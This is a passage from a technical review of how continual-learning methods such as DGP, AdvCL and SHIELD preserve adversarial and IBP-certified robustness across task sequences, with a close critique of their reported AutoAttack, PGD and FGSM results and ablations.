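Accuracy under attack fell more than clean accuracy on every task. On task 2, between 58% and 73% of the images that withstood PGD at first still withstood it at the end. These bounds follow from the same reasoning as the bounds on certificate retention.

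These scores are suspiciously high for class-incremental learning, which is how Jia and colleagues describe their setting. With the same architecture, attack and radius, Mi and colleagues reached only 50.93% when they trained on all ten classes at once. The scores would be easier to explain if the network had to choose only between the two classes of each task. The comparison between selection methods is still informative, since Jia and colleagues tested all three in the same way.

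### Projecting updates to keep input gradients stable

Ru and colleagues designed double gradient projection (DGP) for cases where storing old images is not allowed. DGP aims to preserve the robustness produced by a separate defence, usually a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. When this gradient is small, small changes to the image barely change the loss.

To the condition $X^l\,\Delta W^l = 0$ of ordinary gradient projection (GPM), DGP adds a second one on how the inputs $X^l$ to layer $l$ respond to the pixels:

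$$\frac{\partial X^l}{\partial X}\,\Delta W^l = 0 .$$

If both conditions hold exactly in every layer, the logits on the old images and the gradients of those logits stay the same. After each task, DGP uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions in both matrices, then removes the components along those directions from all later weight updates. DGP needs a task's images only while it is learning that task.

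In the first layer, the second condition would forbid almost every change, because the layer's inputs are the pixels. Ru and colleagues therefore give each task its own first layer, both in their method and in the comparison methods. On the photograph benchmarks, each task also has its own output layer. The model must be told the task at test time, even on Permuted MNIST, so all the results are task-incremental.

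The second matrix is too large to decompose, so DGP replaces each gradient with its sum over all pixels. This weakens the protection considerably. For example, suppose a neuron receives two pixels unchanged from the layer below, and both equal 1 in an old image. Changing the neuron's weights from $(1, 0)$ to $(3, -2)$ leaves its output and the sum of its gradients at 1, so DGP permits the change. But a perturbation of radius $\epsilon$ can now move the output by $5\epsilon$ instead of $\epsilon$.

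Even the full condition covers only the gradient at the image itself, and a ReLU can switch elsewhere in the box. Ru and colleagues checked gradient stability by measuring the cosine similarity between old and new gradients on images from the first task, which declined only slowly with DGP. But cosine similarity ignores length, so it would not change if a gradient doubled in size.

The accuracies below, in per cent, are for ten tasks. Every method includes the gradient penalty.

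| Method | Permuted MNIST, clean | Permuted MNIST, AutoAttack at 20/255 | Split CIFAR-100, clean | Split CIFAR-100, AutoAttack at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection against forgetting | 36.8 | 14.1 | 19.4 | 10.3 |
| EWC | 84.9 | 39.4 | 30.5 | 12.6 |
| GEM | 96.4 | 12.1 | 47.7 | 21.2 |
| GPM | 97.2 | 70.4 | 53.7 | 34.4 |
| DGP | 97.6 | 81.6 | 48.0 | 36.6 |

GPM alone preserves much of the robustness, although its condition applies only to unperturbed images. The second projection adds 11.2 points on Permuted MNIST but only 2.2 on Split CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy also drops by 5.7 points. Ru and colleagues suggest that the extra forbidden directions leave the network less freedom to learn new tasks.

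The radii vary between attacks as well as between datasets:

| Benchmark | AutoAttack | PGD | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted and Rotated MNIST | 20/255 | 40/255 | 25/255 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 4/255 |
| Split miniImageNet | 2/255 | 4/255 | 2/255 |

The paper gives two values for PGD without defining them. The table lists the larger as the radius and the smaller as the step size, but this is an assumption. If it is correct, AutoAttack had only half PGD's radius in every experiment, so it was a more favourable test for the methods than it appears. At larger radii, every method lost most of its robustness on a task after two or three further tasks. Ru and colleagues chose smaller radii because DGP's advantage is visible at them. Their results therefore show that robustness can survive a task sequence at modest radii, but not that it can at the radii used in most robustness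 research.

Cho and colleagues also try to preserve gradients, but in class-incremental learning. They found that after further tasks, all the methods they compared had input gradients on old images that differed substantially from the original ones. The second derivatives had changed as well. Their method, FLAIR, trains the new classes without pushing on the old logits and uses the previous network's outputs on attacked images as targets for the old classes. A further term asks the new network to preserve the difference between the outputs on a clean image and its attacked version. For a small perturbation $\delta$ this difference is approximately

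$$\nabla f(x)^\top \delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H(x)\,\delta ,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. Matching it therefore constrains both kinds of derivative without the cost of computing them. FLAIR outperformed the other methods in their tests. If it has no stored images, however, it can match the two networks only on new images, and nothing forces the match to extend to old ones.

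### Frozen robust features

Robustness can also carry over to a new task when the network is not trained on attacks for that task. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, froze the feature layers of an adversarially trained network and trained a new classifier on them. The resulting network kept much of the original's robustness. When they retrained all the layers, a penalty that kept the features close to the original ones helped preserve robustness.

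The direct bound on logit differences may explain why this works. A perturbation that moves the frozen features by at most $r$ can reduce the difference between two of the new classifier's logits by at most $|w_y - w_j|\cdot r$. The new task therefore stays robust when the features move little and the weights are moderate. But the feature layers were trained to resist perturbations on the old images, and $r$ may be much larger on images that look different.

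### Sequences of attacks and sequences of text tasks

In the work described so far, the classes or images change from task to task. In *Defense without Forgetting* (2024), the classes stay the same and the attack changes. The network has to learn to resist each new attack without losing its resistance to earlier ones. This setting is closest to domain-incremental learning, because the network uses the same classifier for all attacks.

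The paper's method, AIR, stores no examples of old attacks. Instead, it augments images produced with the new attack and trains the network to stay consistent with its earlier outputs on them. This can work because an attacked image of a cat still looks like a cat and lies close to the original, whichever attack produced it. *SHIELD* compares against both AIR and DGP, although AIR addresses a different problem. That problem does not arise with a certificate, because a new attack within an image's certified radius gives no reason to retrain on that image.

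*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies adversarial training to the three-billion-weight version of the language model Llama 3.2. The model learns six tasks in sequence, from detecting anger in tweets to writing headlines, and training changes only a small set of added weights. The prompt describes the task, so the setting is close to task-incremental learning.

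Their method, AdvCL, perturbs the embeddings, the vectors that represent the words of a text. It has three parts:

- Intra-Smooth trains the model on perturbations that raise the loss. In the main experiments their Euclidean length is at most 0.10.
- Proto-Clip penalises text representations that lie too close to the current task's average.
- Inter-Align perturbs texts towards the previous task's average representation and trains the model to answer them correctly.

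The robustness scores are averages over five attacks: FGSM, two versions of PGD, random noise and changes to the words themselves. With plain sequential training, average performance was 55.21 on clean texts and 37.47 under attack. AdvCL raised these scores to 56.64 and 44.22, and cut forgetting under attack from 8.78 to 2.76 points. Intra-Smooth alone raised the score under attack to 43.23, while Proto-Clip alone lowered it to 36.24.

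Averaging over attacks overstates the model's robustness, because an input is safe only if every attack fails. The scores also combine accuracy with word overlap for the two writing tasks, so they do not measure the fraction of inputs that are robust. Many perturbed embeddings do not correspond to any actual text.

### What attack accuracy can and cannot say about certificates

PGD overestimated robustness in some of Ru and colleagues' experiments. On Permuted MNIST, GEM's accuracy was 75.5% under PGD at radius 40/255 but 12.1% under AutoAttack at 20/255. Every perturbation allowed at 20/255 is also allowed at 40/255, so at most 12.1% of the test images can be robust at the larger radius. PGD therefore failed to find an existing successful perturbation for at least 63.4% of the images. DGP's accuracy was 81.2% under PGD but 75.8% under single-step FGSM at a smaller radius, so PGD also failed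 to find one for at least 5.4% of the images in that case.

In some published results, accuracy is higher under attack than on clean images. On Split CIFAR-100, DGP's accuracy was 67.2% under FGSM and 48.0% on clean images, and every other method was also more accurate under FGSM. A well-designed attack could not produce these figures, because it would keep the original image whenever its perturbation failed and so could never raise accuracy.

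In the task-incremental results of Mi and colleagues, accuracy is usually slightly higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, even though AutoAttack is the stronger attack. One possible reason is that AutoAttack stopped as soon as any wrong class had the highest logit, even if that class was later ruled out because it belonged to another task. In their class-incremental results, where no classes are ruled out, accuracy is always lower under AutoAttack.

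Such errors are a particular problem when comparing a network before and after an update. If further training enlarges the logits until PGD's gradients vanish, accuracy under attack can stay constant or rise while robustness falls.

Attack accuracy does set an upper limit on certificate retention. Let $A_{t,s}$ be the attack accuracy on task $s$ after task $t$, measured on the same images and at the same radius as the certificates. A certified image withstands every attack, so

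$$K_{t,s} \;\le\; \frac{A_{t,s}}{V_{s,s}} .$$

If 80% of a task's images had certificates at first and attack accuracy is now 60%, retention is at most 75%. Attack accuracy gives no lower limit on retention, because a network can have high attack accuracy after an update and no certificates at all, as De Palma's attack-trained networks illustrate.

The results still give some indication of how certificates are likely to fare. The next table compares the average drop in performance on earlier tasks for clean and attacked inputs, in percentage points, or in score points for the text tasks. All the experiments are task-incremental or close to it. Ru and colleagues measure the drop from the accuracy just after learning, while the others measure it from the best score.

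| Method and benchmark | Attack | Loss, clean | Loss, attacked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on new data, Split CIFAR-10 | PGD, 8/255 | 34.4 | 54.6 | Mi and colleagues |
| The same with 200 stored images | PGD, 8/255 | 10.2 | 36.9 | Mi and colleagues |
| GPM, Permuted MNIST | AutoAttack, 20/255 | 1 | 11 | Ru and colleagues |
| DGP, Permuted MNIST | AutoAttack, 20/255 | 1 | 1 | Ru and colleagues |
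| GPM, Split CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | 10 | 13 | Ru and colleagues |
| DGP, Split CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | 13 | 12 | Ru and colleagues |
| Sequential training, six text tasks | Average of five | 3.4 | 8.8 | Liu and colleagues |

Except with DGP, robustness declines more than clean accuracy, sometimes by a factor of ten. Certificates would probably decline at least as fast in these networks, because they can also fail when the bounds become loose. DGP's results suggest that limiting a network's sensitivity to its inputs helps, but DGP's conditions apply only at single points. To protect IBP certificates, a method would have to limit the term $|\Delta W|\,r$, in which positive and negative weight changes cannot cancel. IBP-trained networks may also lose robustness at different rates, since the networks in the table were trained with attacks or gradient penalties, or had no defence.

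## SHIELD: interval training with a separate generated network for each task

SHIELD combines IBP training with a hypernetwork that generates a separate classifier for each task. It doesn't train on attacked images or keep images from old tasks. Separate weights should limit forgetting, and the interval loss should make each classifier easy to certify. Krukowski and colleagues report high accuracy under attack, but their ablations suggest that much of this accuracy does not come from the interval loss.

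### From a task embedding to a classifier

Each task $t$ has an embedding $e_t$, a vector of between 24 and 512 trainable numbers. The hypernetwork $H$, with weights $\Phi$, turns the embedding into a full set of classifier weights:

$$\theta_t = H(e_t;\Phi).$$

A training step on task $t$ then runs as follows:

1. The hypernetwork generates $\theta_t$.
2. The classifier with these weights processes a batch of images, both as single points and as boxes.
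3. The resulting logits and bounds go into the loss, together with a penalty that protects earlier tasks.
4. Gradient descent changes $\Phi$ and $e_t$. The classifier's weights change only because the hypernetwork generates new ones at the next step.

After the last step on a task, its embedding stays frozen. At test time, the model uses the task's identity to pick an embedding and regenerates the classifier from it.

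A hypernetwork with a single linear layer, $\theta_t = \Phi e_t$, shows why this design limits forgetting without preventing it. A gradient step on the second task has the form $\Delta\Phi = g\,e_2^\top$ for some vector $g$. It changes the first task's weights by

$$\Delta\Phi\, e_1 = (e_2\cdot e_1)\,g .$$

If the two embeddings are perpendicular, the first classifier does not change. If they are unit vectors 60 degrees apart, its weights move half as far as those of the second classifier. SHIELD's hypernetworks have hidden layers, so the same thing happens in their last layer, with the values of the hidden units in place of the embeddings.

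Generating the classifier's weights requires a large hypernetwork. On the MNIST benchmarks, the classifier has two hidden layers of 256 neurons each and 269,322 weights, including biases. With 100 units in the hypernetwork's last hidden layer, its output layer alone has about 27 million weights. The network that Ru and colleagues used for DGP has about two million. For Split CIFAR-100, Krukowski and colleagues therefore reduce each fully connected layer of the classifier, a version of the convolutional network AlexNet, to 100 neurons. They also replace max pooling with average pooling, which gives more stable interval bounds. The classifier for Split miniImageNet is a ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network.

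Training takes about 38 minutes on Permuted MNIST, a little over two hours on Split CIFAR-100 and more than nine hours on Split miniImageNet.

### The loss and its schedules

The loss on task $t$ adds a penalty to the two terms that Gowal and colleagues introduced for IBP training:

$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z,y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z,y) + \frac{\beta}{t-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\big\|H(e_s;\Phi^*) - H(e_s;\Phi)\big\|^2 .$$

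Here $\hat z$ are the worst-case logits, $\Phi^*$ are the hypernetwork's weights just before task $t$, and the last term is absent for the first task. The penalty measures how far the weights generated for each earlier task have moved since task $t$ began.

This penalty gives old tasks limited protection. It averages over the old tasks, so each one counts for less as the sequence grows. On the tenth task of Split CIFAR-100, where $\beta$ is 0.01, moving one old classifier's weights by a distance of 1 adds $0.01/9 \approx 0.0011$ to the loss. The reference point $\Phi^*$ is also updated with each task, so small changes can accumulate without being measured against an old classifier's original weights. Finally, the penalty treats all weights alike, although changes of the same length can have different effects on the interval bounds.

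No term in the loss computes the certified margin of an image from an earlier task. An earlier version of *SHIELD* argued that all old certificates would remain valid, but this assumed that training minimises both the interval loss and the penalty. In one test, $\beta$ values of 0.01 and 1.0 gave stable accuracy, while 0.001 led to significant forgetting of the fifth and sixth tasks.

Within each task, SHIELD uses schedules similar to those of Gowal and colleagues. The perturbation radius grows linearly until the midpoint of training and then stays at its target. Three accounts in *SHIELD* of how $\kappa$ falls from 1 disagree:

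- In the written description, $\kappa$ reaches 1/2 at the midpoint.
- The formula for step $i$ of $E$ is $\kappa_i = \max\{1/2,\; 1 - i/(2E)\}$, which gives 3/4 at the midpoint and 1/2 only at the last step.
- The pseudocode stops updating $\kappa$ at the midpoint, which leaves it at 3/4.

The interval loss therefore has a weight of 1/2 throughout the second half of training, a weight that rises from 1/4 to 1/2, or a constant weight of 1/4. Anyone repeating the experiments would have to check the code to see which is correct.

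### Interval MixUp

MixUp, as described earlier, blends two images and their labels in the same proportion. With a random mixing share $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the blended image is $\lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j$, and the cross-entropy loss is the corresponding average of the losses for the two labels. Interval MixUp, the variant in SHIELD, also needs a box around each blend. If $\epsilon$ is the current radius in the schedule, the box has radius

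$$\epsilon_{\text{blend}} = |2\lambda - 1|\,\epsilon .$$

The radius is full for an unblended image, where $\lambda$ is 0 or 1, and zero for an equal blend, because the blend's target is a tie between two classes, with no margin to protect.

The two-input network from the earlier sections shows why the radius should shrink for blends of two images. Take the image $(2,1)$ from the first class and $(1,2)$ from the second, with a radius of 0.3. Both images have a clean margin of 1 and a certified margin of 0.4. With $\lambda = 0.7$ the blend is $(1.7, 1.3)$, and its clean margin in favour of the first class is only 0.4. At the full radius its certified margin would be $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$, so the interval loss would heavily penalise a network that already certifies both original images. Interval MixUp reduces the radius to $0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12$, which raises the blend's certified margin to $0.4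 - 0.24 = 0.16$. The radius and the certified margin are then both 0.4 times their values for the original images.

Most boxes stay fairly large because SHIELD draws $\lambda$ from a symmetric Beta distribution that favours values near 0 and 1. The distribution's parameter is 0.1 on the MNIST benchmarks, 0.2 on Split miniImageNet and 0.3 on Split CIFAR-100, which gives average radii of 88%, 80% and 73% of $\epsilon$, respectively.

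The smaller radius applies only to training. IBP must still certify every test image on its full box.

Krukowski and colleagues also tried quadratic, logarithmic and cosine rules for shrinking the radius, with one seed each. On Permuted MNIST, the choice of rule made almost no difference. On Split CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack was 63.89% with the linear rule and 58.87% with the cosine rule, with clean accuracy falling by a similar amount, partly because the network forgot more. The other settings had been tuned for the linear rule, which gave it an advantage. None of the four rules keeps the radius constant, so the comparison does not show how much shrinking it helps.

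### Results on sequences of ten tasks

The next table compares SHIELD with DGP, the double projection method of Ru and colleagues, after the last of ten tasks. All figures are percentages, and the model is given each image's task. The SHIELD figures are averages over five seeds for clean images and two for AutoAttack.

| Benchmark | Clean, DGP | Clean, SHIELD | Clean, SHIELD with MixUp | AutoAttack, DGP | AutoAttack, SHIELD | AutoAttack, SHIELD with MixUp |
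|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 97.6 | 93.58 | 97.96 | 81.6 | 80.91 | 80.08 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.1 | 95.62 | 98.32 | 81.6 | 85.64 | 82.91 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 48.0 or 67.2 | 64.24 | 67.45 | 36.6 | 60.91 | 63.08 |
| Split miniImageNet | 44.8 | 59.52 | 62.67 | 32.1 | 56.22 | 57.90 |

SHIELD is much more accurate than the other methods under AutoAttack on the two photograph benchmarks. The methods perform similarly on the digit benchmarks, with DGP slightly ahead on Permuted MNIST. Interval MixUp raises clean accuracy by about three to four points on every benchmark, but it raises accuracy under AutoAttack only on the photograph benchmarks, and the gain on Split miniImageNet is well within the standard deviation of 3.08 points.

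The two values for DGP's clean accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 come from the implausible FGSM results that Ru and colleagues reported. Krukowski and colleagues assumed that the clean and FGSM columns had been mislabelled and swapped them, which makes DGP's clean accuracy 67.2%. The assumption is reasonable, but it conflicts with Ru and colleagues' statement that DGP was slightly worse than GPM on clean images. That statement fits the columns as printed (48.0% against 53.7%) but not as swapped (67.2% against 58.2%). The swap does not affect the AutoAttack column.

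Krukowski and colleagues copied the DGP results instead of rerunning the method, and read those for Split miniImageNet off a graph. The two methods also used different networks, since SHIELD generates a complete classifier for each task and DGP shares most layers among tasks. The gap in the table therefore cannot be credited to interval training alone.

SHIELD with MixUp forgets less than DGP on Split CIFAR-100, although the published tables appear to show the opposite. They list a backward transfer of −0.41 for SHIELD and −0.13 for DGP, but the units differ. The DGP figure is a fraction and means a loss of 13 percentage points. The SHIELD figures must be in percentage points, since one variant has a backward transfer of −8.39 and a fraction cannot go below −1, so SHIELD lost less than half a point. An earlier version of the paper did not account for the difference in units and described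 SHIELD's backward transfer as worse than that of GEM and GPM.

### More tasks and changing attacks

To test a longer sequence, Krukowski and colleagues split the 200 classes of TinyImageNet into 40 tasks of five classes. They compared SHIELD with HNET, an earlier method that uses a hypernetwork in the same way but without interval training. The figures are percentages from a single seed.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack, 2/255 | PGD, 2/255 | FGSM, 4/255 |
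|---|---|---|---|---|
| HNET | 63.83 | 46.37 | 45.30 | 49.17 |
| SHIELD with MixUp | 64.33 | 51.78 | 52.83 | 52.36 |

Both methods handle 40 tasks with accuracy above the 20% expected from guessing among five classes. SHIELD is about half a percentage point more accurate on clean images and three to eight points more accurate under attack.

Another experiment followed the protocol of AIR, the method for resisting a sequence of attacks. It used CIFAR-100, with clean images first, then FGSM attacks and then PGD attacks. SHIELD reached 46.25% on clean images, 28.36% under FGSM and 27.82% under PGD, averaged over three seeds. AIR reached 47.08%, 27.34% and 23.04%. Although it never trained on either attack, SHIELD led by almost five points under PGD and by one point under FGSM. The networks differed, however, because Krukowski and colleagues used a smaller, 10-layer version of AIR's architecture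 to fit their hardware.

The same comparison includes a reference result labelled an upper bound, at 45.33%, 30.23% and 21.25%. Both AIR and SHIELD exceed it on clean images and under PGD, so it isn't a true upper bound.

### Attack radii and inconsistent scores

SHIELD mostly faced attacks with a larger radius than it had trained on.

| Benchmark | Training radius | AutoAttack radius | FGSM radius |
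|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted and Rotated MNIST | 0.010 | 0.078 | 0.098 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| Split miniImageNet | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

On the digit benchmarks, AutoAttack could move each pixel almost eight times as far as the boxes used in training allowed. Certificates at the training radius therefore cannot explain the 80.08% result on Permuted MNIST. The two radii are equal only on Split miniImageNet.

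The smaller version of SHIELD, which does not use Interval MixUp, had a training radius of 25/255, or 0.098, on the digit datasets. On Permuted MNIST it reached 88.43% under AutoAttack, compared with 81.6% for DGP, but its clean accuracy was only 90.71%, a reduction typical of interval training. AutoAttack therefore lowered its accuracy by about two points, compared with eighteen for the main version with MixUp. This small drop is the best sign in these experiments that interval training protects against attacks at the radius it covers, although the two versions also differ in network size and use of MixUp. On Split CIFAR-100, where the smaller version had a training radius of 2/255, both its clean accuracy (59.36%) and its AutoAttack accuracy (54.55%) were lower than the main version's.

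The PGD results are hard to compare between methods because Ru and colleagues did not say which of their two PGD settings is the radius. Krukowski and colleagues treat the symbol attached to the larger number as the step size in their TinyImageNet test. If they did the same on MNIST, their radius was 2/255. A radius that small would explain why SHIELD with MixUp classified 97.44% of Permuted MNIST images correctly under PGD, close to its 97.96% on clean images, but only 79.09% under single-step FGSM. DGP's 81.2% under PGD probably comes from a radius of 40/255. If both radii are right, the PGD results for the two methods come from attacks whose radii differ by a factor of 20.

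AutoAttack should be the strongest of the three attacks at any given radius, yet several of its scores suggest otherwise:

- On Split CIFAR-100, SHIELD with MixUp has 63.08% under AutoAttack and 62.39% under PGD. The different numbers of seeds do not explain this, because the order is the same in runs with one seed.
- On Split miniImageNet, FGSM and AutoAttack have the same radius. For one seed, FGSM left 56.16% of images correct and AutoAttack 60.08%. If both attacked the same network, AutoAttack missed successful perturbations on at least 3.9% of the images.
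- With the quadratic rule for shrinking boxes, accuracy on Split miniImageNet was 55.2% on clean images and 59.2% under AutoAttack. No correct evaluation can produce this.

One possible cause is batch normalisation with statistics from the current batch, which makes the prediction for one image depend on the other images in the batch. AutoAttack drops an image from later attacks once an earlier attack has succeeded on it, which changes the batches. The scores may also come from different training runs.

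Changes in the AutoAttack results between versions of the paper add to the doubt. *SHIELD* first appeared in June 2025 and was last revised in November 2025. In an earlier version, SHIELD without MixUp reached 49.78% under AutoAttack on Split CIFAR-100, while the later figure is 60.91%. Accuracy on clean images and under FGSM is identical to two decimal places in both versions, which suggests that the networks were the same. If the radius was also the same, the lower figure is the better estimate, because a perturbation that fooled a network still fools it even if a later attack doesn't find it. SHIELD's lead over DGP would then be 13 points instead of 24, which is still clear, but the exact AutoAttack figures for the photograph benchmarks deserve little weight.

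The accuracy of both SHIELD and HNET under PGD levels off after 10 to 25 steps and stays about the same up to 200. More PGD steps would therefore probably not change the results, although a different attack might.

### What the interval loss contributes

If SHIELD's robustness came from interval training, switching that training off should remove most of the robustness. Krukowski and colleagues tested this on Split CIFAR-100 by varying the loss weight $\kappa$, using Interval MixUp and two seeds. Training uses only the ordinary classification loss at $\kappa = 1$ and only the worst-case loss at $\kappa = 0$. Accuracies are in per cent, and backward transfer is measured on clean images in percentage points.

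| $\kappa$ | Clean | AutoAttack | PGD | FGSM | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.93 | 61.24 | 60.10 | 45.01 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 67.45 | 63.08 | 62.39 | 46.48 | −0.41 |
| 1 | 64.55 | 56.58 | 58.94 | 45.54 | −8.39 |

Without the interval loss, SHIELD's accuracy under AutoAttack is still 56.58%. That is 20 points above DGP, or about three quarters of the full method's lead on this benchmark. The interval loss adds 6.5 points under AutoAttack, 3.5 under PGD and less than one under FGSM.

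Some of this gain comes from less forgetting. For ten tasks, the average accuracy measured just after learning each task is $\mathrm{ACC} - 0.9\,\mathrm{BWT}$, which gives $64.55 + 7.55 = 72.1\%$ without the interval loss and 67.8% with $\kappa = 0.5$. The ordinary loss therefore produces better classifiers at first, but they lose more accuracy during later tasks. Interval training seems to make the generated classifiers less sensitive to changes in their weights, plausibly because penalising large responses to changed inputs also discourages the large weights that amplify changes in earlier layers.

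The interval loss improves robustness beyond its effect on forgetting. At the end of the sequence, AutoAttack lowers accuracy by 8.0 points at $\kappa = 1$, 4.4 at $\kappa = 0.5$ and 3.7 at $\kappa = 0$.

A surprisingly high share of correct classifications, about 88%, survives AutoAttack in a network trained without an interval loss, adversarial training or a gradient penalty. At the same radius, the figure is around 60% for GPM, which Ru and colleagues combined with a gradient penalty. The small classifier and problems with AutoAttack may each explain part of the difference.

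MixUp, which blends images, may also provide some of the robustness that one might otherwise attribute to interval training. At $\kappa = 1$ the boxes have no effect on training, so Interval MixUp becomes ordinary MixUp. This version kept 45.54% accuracy under FGSM at a radius of 4/255, almost as much as full SHIELD. HNET, which has neither MixUp nor an interval loss, lost accuracy steeply on Split CIFAR-100 under FGSM, even at small radii. In the 40-task TinyImageNet test, SHIELD used both and HNET used neither, so SHIELD's lead of 5.4 points under AutoAttack reflects the combined effect of MixUp and interval training.

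Another ablation keeps interval training and Interval MixUp but replaces the hypernetwork with one shared network for all tasks, using EWC to protect weights that mattered for old ones. Over five seeds, clean accuracy was 58.77% on Permuted MNIST and 15.97% on Split CIFAR-100, compared with 97.96% and 67.45% for SHIELD. The CIFAR-100 result is close to what a network would score if it had forgotten every task except the last. With 67% accuracy on that task and random guesses among ten classes on the other nine, the average would be $(67 + 9\times 10)/10 = 15.7\%$.

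IBP training therefore does not prevent forgetting in a shared network, and SHIELD's results depend on separate weights. The ablation does not show that a hypernetwork is the best way to produce those weights. Ten separate IBP-trained classifiers, which cannot forget, would be a more demanding comparison.

All these ablations measure accuracy, but the interval loss probably matters more for certification. IBP bounds are usually very loose without interval training, so SHIELD with $\kappa = 1$ could have almost the same accuracy under attack as the full method but certify hardly any inputs. Measuring verified accuracy in the same ablation would test this.

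### Verified accuracy

*SHIELD* reports verified accuracy only in figures, one of them based on a single seed, and gives no table of exact values or comparison with another method. One figure plots average verified accuracy on Permuted MNIST against the perturbation radius for the best network from the main experiments. It covers only results after the last task, so it cannot show how many certificates were lost as the network learned the tasks.

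Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on verified accuracy at the same radius. After the last task, SHIELD with MixUp has an accuracy under FGSM of 79.09% on Permuted MNIST at 25/255, 46.48% on Split CIFAR-100 at 4/255 and 54.1% on Split miniImageNet at 2/255. Its verified accuracies can be no higher than these, and may be much lower because FGSM is a weak attack. On the first two benchmarks, the radius is also several times the training radius, and nothing in the loss encourages tight bounds at radii that large.

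Verified accuracy on the MNIST digits may well be high at the training radius of 0.01, but that radius is easy to certify. Research on certified training normally uses radii of 0.1 or more for MNIST, and at 0.1 plain IBP training already certifies about 98% of test images when a network learns all ten digits at once. The training radius of 2/255 on Split miniImageNet is closer to common practice, since it is one of the two standard radii for CIFAR-10.

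## Class-incremental learning: more rival classes and an unknown task

In class-incremental learning, an input can lose its certificate even if the old weights never change. A newly added class may outscore the correct one somewhere in the box, or the model, which has to infer the task, may infer the wrong one.

### Every new class is a rival

Suppose one network produces the logits for all classes, and a new task adds output neurons but leaves the old weights fixed. The old logits keep their bounds, so the certified margin becomes

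$$M_{\text{new}}(x) = \min\Big(M_{\text{old}}(x),\; \underline{z}_y - \max_{k\ \text{new}} \overline{z}_k\Big).$$

The margin can stay the same or fall, but it cannot rise.

In the two-input network from the earlier sections, the input $(2,1)$ has a certified margin of 0.4 at radius 0.3. Adding a third class whose logit is 1.5 times the second hidden value makes the clean logits 2, 1 and 1.5, so the network still classifies the input correctly. But the new logit ranges over $[1.05, 1.95]$, and the certified margin falls to $1.7 - 1.95 = -0.25$. This is a true robustness failure, because on the permitted input $(1.7, 1.3)$ the new class has a logit of 1.95 and the correct class has 1.7.

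If the factor were at most 1 instead of 1.5, the new class would not lower the margin, because its logit would never exceed the second one. A factor above 1 lowers the margin in the same way that update A did by scaling the second logit.

In task-incremental learning, the model is given each image's task. If the third class belongs to another task, the model compares only the first two logits, and the margin stays at 0.4.

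On Split CIFAR-100, an image from the first task has nine rival classes just after training on that task and 99 at the end of the sequence. If each of the 90 new classes had an independent 1% chance of invalidating the image's certificate, the certificate would survive with probability $0.99^{90} \approx 40\%$. Real classes are not independent, but even rare failures add up over this many rivals.

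Training on new data alone does little to keep the new logits low on old images, since no old image is there to penalise a high one. If the layers before the output stay fixed, however, one can check old certificates without the images. It is enough to store the lower bound $\underline{z}_y$ and the box entering the last layer, with centre $m$ and radius $r$. A new class with weights $w_k$ and bias $b_k$ leaves the certificate intact if

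$$w_k\cdot m + b_k + |w_k|\cdot r \;<\; \underline{z}_y .$$

### Choosing the task by entropy

SHIELD has no common list of logits, because each task has its own generated network. Scores from different networks are hard to compare, since each network has learned to separate only its own classes. In the class-incremental setting, *SHIELD* therefore first guesses the task:

1. The hypernetwork generates the classifier for every task.
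2. Each classifier computes its class probabilities $p_j$ for the image.
3. For each task $t$, the system computes the entropy $\psi_t = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$.
4. It picks the task with the lowest entropy and returns the top class from that task's classifier.

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when $K$ classes are equally likely. The rule assumes that the classifier for the correct task is the most confident.

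The rule comes from *Continual learning with hypernetworks* (von Oswald, Henning and colleagues, 2019), which introduced HNET, the hypernetwork method without interval training. On Permuted MNIST, accuracy was 97.57% when HNET was given the task and 91.75% when it had to infer it. On Split MNIST, accuracy fell much further, from 99.79% to 69.48%. Shuffled pixels are probably like noise for a network trained on a different shuffle, while a network trained on 0 and 1 can classify a 7 as a 1 with high confidence.

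*Exemplar-Free Continual Transformer with Convolutions* (2023) attributes wrong task guesses to the cross-entropy loss, which tends to make networks highly confident even on images unlike their training data. Its method averages each network's predictions over several altered views of the image and compares the entropies of the averages, which improves the guesses considerably. IBP could in principle handle such a rule if the alterations are flips and crops, because these only rearrange or remove pixels and so turn one box into another.

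### A certified label with an uncertified task

Suppose the first task is to tell cats from dogs, the second is to tell cars from trucks, and the image shows a cat. With two classes, the entropy depends only on the size of the gap between the logits, and a larger gap means lower entropy. The animal network's gap is the cat logit minus the dog logit, and the vehicle network's is the car logit minus the truck logit.

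| Network | Clean gap | Gap in the box | Clean entropy | Entropy in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.5 | 1 to 4 | 0.27 | 0.09 to 0.58 |
| Vehicles | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.48 | 0.27 to 0.66 |

On the unperturbed image, the system selects the animal network and outputs "cat". The cat label is certified within the animal network because that network's gap never falls below 1. But the bounds allow an animal gap of 1 and a vehicle gap of 2.5 at the same time. For such an input, the system would switch to the vehicle network and output "car".

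Such an input may not exist, because the perturbation that lowers the animal network's confidence may differ from the one that raises the vehicle network's confidence. IBP can't detect this, since it bounds the two networks separately.

Having to choose the task can greatly reduce the certified radius. If both networks are linear, their ranges shrink in proportion to the radius. The bounds then certify the label alone up to 1.67 times the original radius, but they rule out a switch of task only below 0.4 times that radius.

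Freezing the animal network is no longer enough to preserve the certificate. Suppose a later update doubles the vehicle network's logits. This changes none of that network's own labels or certificates, but its clean gap rises to 3, and the system now classifies even the unperturbed cat as a car. Every task's network can therefore affect the predictions for every other task's images. Even if all the old networks are frozen, each new task adds a competing network.

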